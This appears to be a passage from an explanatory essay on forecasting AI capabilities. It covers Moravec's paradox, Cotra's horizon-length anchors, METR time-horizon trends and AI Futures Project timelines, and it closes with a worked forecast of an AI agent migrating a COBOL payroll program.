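He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The 20% estimate depends mostly on the upper limit, which is the least certain number. If the search needs at most 10³⁵ FLOP, the same formula gives 60%. Also, unlike evolution, researchers don't search blindly, so the computation they have used may be a poor measure of how close they are.

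A more basic problem is that the brain's computing budget is the same for every task. One brain learns both algebra and plumbing, so we can't use its computing power to predict which of the two AI will master first. The budget also doesn't apply to tasks that no person has done. When Erdil wrote, no one had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI helped to prove it the following year.

### Moravec's paradox

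Erdil ranks tasks using Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In its original form, the paradox is that formal reasoning is easy to build into machines, while human-level perception and movement are hard. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Natural selection has improved our sight and movement for far longer than our ability to do algebra, so engineers have more to catch up with. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, finds this incomplete, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions,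 but communication meets only the first, because communicating better is little use to an animal whose companions can't understand it.

Evolution can't have encoded these skills directly in the brain's connections, because the genome is too small. It holds a few hundred megabytes, while recording the brain's about 100 trillion connections would take roughly 100 terabytes. Erdil concludes that evolution mostly improved the brain's design and how it learns. On this view, people learn to walk from little experience because they inherit an excellent algorithm for it, but they have no such algorithm for calculus.

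Erdil also suggests a measure that anyone can take before an AI system tries the task, which is how much better the best people are than the median person after equal training. People vary little in skills that evolution has selected for over a long time. Almost everyone can walk across a cluttered room, while one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks controlling muscles is harder than speaking, and speaking is harder than chess. People tend to rank them the other way because they call a task easy if nearly everyone does it well. The measure can mislead where luck creates the variation, as in stock picking, and he treats it as one signal among several.

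In December 2024, Erdil used this reasoning and the amount of training data available to predict which work AI would automate early. His list contained the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and much of senior management. He expected AI to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

### Did abstract reasoning fall first?

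This broadly happened. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture. That month, Artificial Analysis also published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested language models on ten tasks controlling a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

Systems made for robots do better on narrow work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is still one failure in 25 attempts at a task most adults could learn in a morning. Factory parts are also the same and in much the same places every day, while a plumber works in a different kitchen each time.

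AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably pack boxes, as the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't predict the gap between the two. Factories were already testing robots in the month of the proof, though someone who heard the prediction in 2024 might have expected robots to be decades behind.

Wei's verifier's law could also explain this order, because mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms but its proofs are also easy to check. To separate the two explanations, we need tasks for which they predict different results. Designing a useful test of AI systems is a recent skill whose results are hard to check. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, as Newsroom America reported, which counts in favour of the verifier's law. Packing car parts relies on old skills, but it is easy to check with a camera whether the part is in the box. Robots took longer to learn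 this than language models took to learn competition mathematics, which counts in favour of the evolutionary explanation, or of Erdil's point about data, since the internet holds far more text than records of touch. Both explanations seem partly right. A forecaster should expect early success where a task is both recent and easy to check, and be less confident where only one of these is true.

### How length entered the forecasts

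Neither explanation uses the length of a task. Length became important to forecasts in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One of her inputs was the effective horizon length. This is how much experience a model needs, on average, to find out whether a small change has made it better or worse. In simplified form:

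training computation = computation per second of experience × effective horizon length in seconds × number of such lessons

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. If a model could learn to run a company only from how the company fared, its horizon might be years. Cotra considered three ranges of horizons, with upper ends of about 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years. Each upper end is a thousand times the previous one and requires a thousand times as much computation. If the largest affordable training run grew fourfold every year, each move to the next range would add five years to the forecast.

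METR's time horizon has a similar name but measures the length of task that a trained system can complete. The two measures would match only if a system had to learn week-long tasks by trying them and waiting for the result. The systems of 2026 learned mostly from much quicker feedback, yet they can complete some software tasks that take a person a week. Much of what they learned evidently carries over to longer tasks, which makes Cotra's longest range look too pessimistic, at least for software.

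After 2025, many forecasters dropped training costs from their forecasts and extended METR's time-horizon trend directly. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa names the long-run trend and its extrapolation to one month of work (167 working hours) as the original paper's most important results. The extrapolation reached one month in 2030. A time horizon of one working week in November 2026 would need about two more doublings to reach one month, which would take until mid-2027 at 3.6 months per doubling.

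### One assumption, 22 years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters have to assume how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing this number alone can move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050.

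A simplified calculation shows why. Start from a horizon of one working week, and suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | Six doublings (about 15 months of one person's work) | Twelve doublings (about 80 years of work) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% less time than the one before | 15 months | 21 months |
| The same time | 22 months | 43 months |
| 15% more time | 32 months | 104 months |

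In the top row, the doublings speed up so much that the horizon becomes infinite after 24 months. The actual model applies its factor to the effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) that each doubling requires, rather than to calendar time, but small differences in the factor compound in the same way.

Past results can't show which row is right. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time did not correspond to equal increases in difficulty even within METR's existing tasks, and nobody has data on tasks that take years. Choosing a row therefore requires an argument about the tasks themselves, so even a forecast from a trend relies on judgments about the nature of the tasks.

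Cotra argues that later doublings may be easier because longer projects are easier to divide. Nobody can usefully share out an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. A day spent writing a small game divides into parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month's work divides fairly well, and teams always divide projects that take years. If long projects are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks, agents that reliably do 80 hours of work could complete a project of any size, with some acting as managers. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Newman's experience at Scalyr, where larger projects needed new skills, is evidence against later doublings being easier.

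Kwa mentions a more abstract argument that growth will speed up. An AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on its time horizon, so the curve must eventually rise faster than any steady doubling. That may well be true, but it leaves open when the faster growth begins.

Because of this uncertainty, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked for other trends in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project. They also object that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings,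 or 21 months, so his estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

A METR study found a current uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. The uplift's excess over 1 is fifteen times larger in the second case, but the date moves by only 20 months, far less than changing the assumption about doublings can move it.

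### The record so far

Cotra's forecasts are unusually easy to score. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted what the longest measured horizon would be at the end of the year.

| | 50% horizon on software tasks |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend, extended to December 2026 | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: about 15 to 40) |
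| Cotra's guess in March | Over 100 hours |
| Reported in November | About a working week |

By early March, Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours and had at least once solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

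Assuming a 40-hour working week, the November level is well above the January median and at the top of the range Cotra gave. It is less than half the March guess, though the year isn't over. The comparison is rough because Faisal takes the November level from a news report and METR had changed its tasks since January. Measurement had also become fragile. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

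The trend held here, but it was difficult to choose which stretch of it to extend, and the recent stretch gave a better forecast. From a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025, a doubling every seven months gives 18 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, published two weeks after Cotra's forecast, gives 40 hours.

The AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from cutting the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August his median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

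In November the group was surprised again, this time by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimate that AI alone accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

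Forecasters have also erred by predicting too much. *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, described rapid progress leading to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The gap looks much larger for ordinary work. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 110 times as long as those he estimates for real work inside OpenAI and Google, though his comparison has the weaknesses described earlier. He still calls some of these forecasters' predictions stunningly accurate.

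### A worked forecast

Suppose a town council wants to replace its payroll program, written decades ago in the business language COBOL, with one in Python that produces exactly the same payslips. Nobody has given this job to an AI agent. A contractor who has never seen the program estimates that the job would take 80 hours. What is the chance that a leading agent succeeds in December 2026?

A forecast can start from the trend. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the illustrative slope of 0.7 used earlier, an 80-hour task has log-odds of −0.7, or a 33% chance of being solved. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so this starting estimate could be anywhere from 18% to 54%.

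Facts about the task then move the estimate. Each row below changes one fact and leaves the others alone.

| Fact | Estimate | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Length:** the 80 hours came from staff who know the program | 9% | METR times newcomers. In METR's own code they took at least five times as long as the maintainers, so the fair comparison is a 400-hour task. |
| **Structure and checking:** the program has four separate parts, and old payslips can test each one | 47% | The agent can retry a part that fails, without redoing the rest. |
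| **Checking:** the council kept no old payslips | Below 33% | The agent can't tell a correct program from one that merely runs, so it has less chance to repair its mistakes. |
| **Familiarity:** the program is in a language used nowhere else | 22% | Renaming everything in a planning puzzle lowered one model's log-odds by about 1.1. Stronger models adapt better, so this takes off half as much. |
| **Missing context:** only the payroll clerk knows some of the rules | Below 33% | Agents do worse on messy tasks than the length of those tasks predicts. |

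The 47% estimate assumes that the agent gets three attempts at each 20-hour part, that the payslips reliably expose errors, and that one part in six needs a skill the agent lacks. With one attempt at each part, the chance of success is 67% per part and only 20% for all four. This is less than the 33% for the whole job because the straight-line formula doesn't treat a long task as a chain of independent short ones, so dividing the work doesn't help by itself. With the same checks, three attempts at each part would raise the figure to 86% if every failure were random. But repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the 47% estimate allows for parts the agent can't do.

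A forecaster can't simply add these changes together, because some of the facts overlap. For example, an unfamiliar language makes the job longer for the contractor too, so the 80 hours may already include part of that difficulty. The old payslips may also leave out rare cases, such as someone who retires halfway through a month, so the agent could pass every test with a program that fails next year.

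Moravec's paradox hardly changes the estimate. The job needs no movement and little perception, and people have only very recently begun translating programs, so the paradox just confirms that the estimate should start from software trends.

The same facts affect the forecast date. On METR's trend, the horizon will reach 80 hours after one more doubling, so an agent should have an even chance of completing the task by about March 2027. For requests from OpenAI's own researchers, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and was doubling about every five months. At that rate it would reach 80 hours at the end of 2028. The earlier date is more reasonable if the contractor received complete written rules and a full set of payslips, and the later date is more reasonable if the clerk still settles unusual cases from memory.
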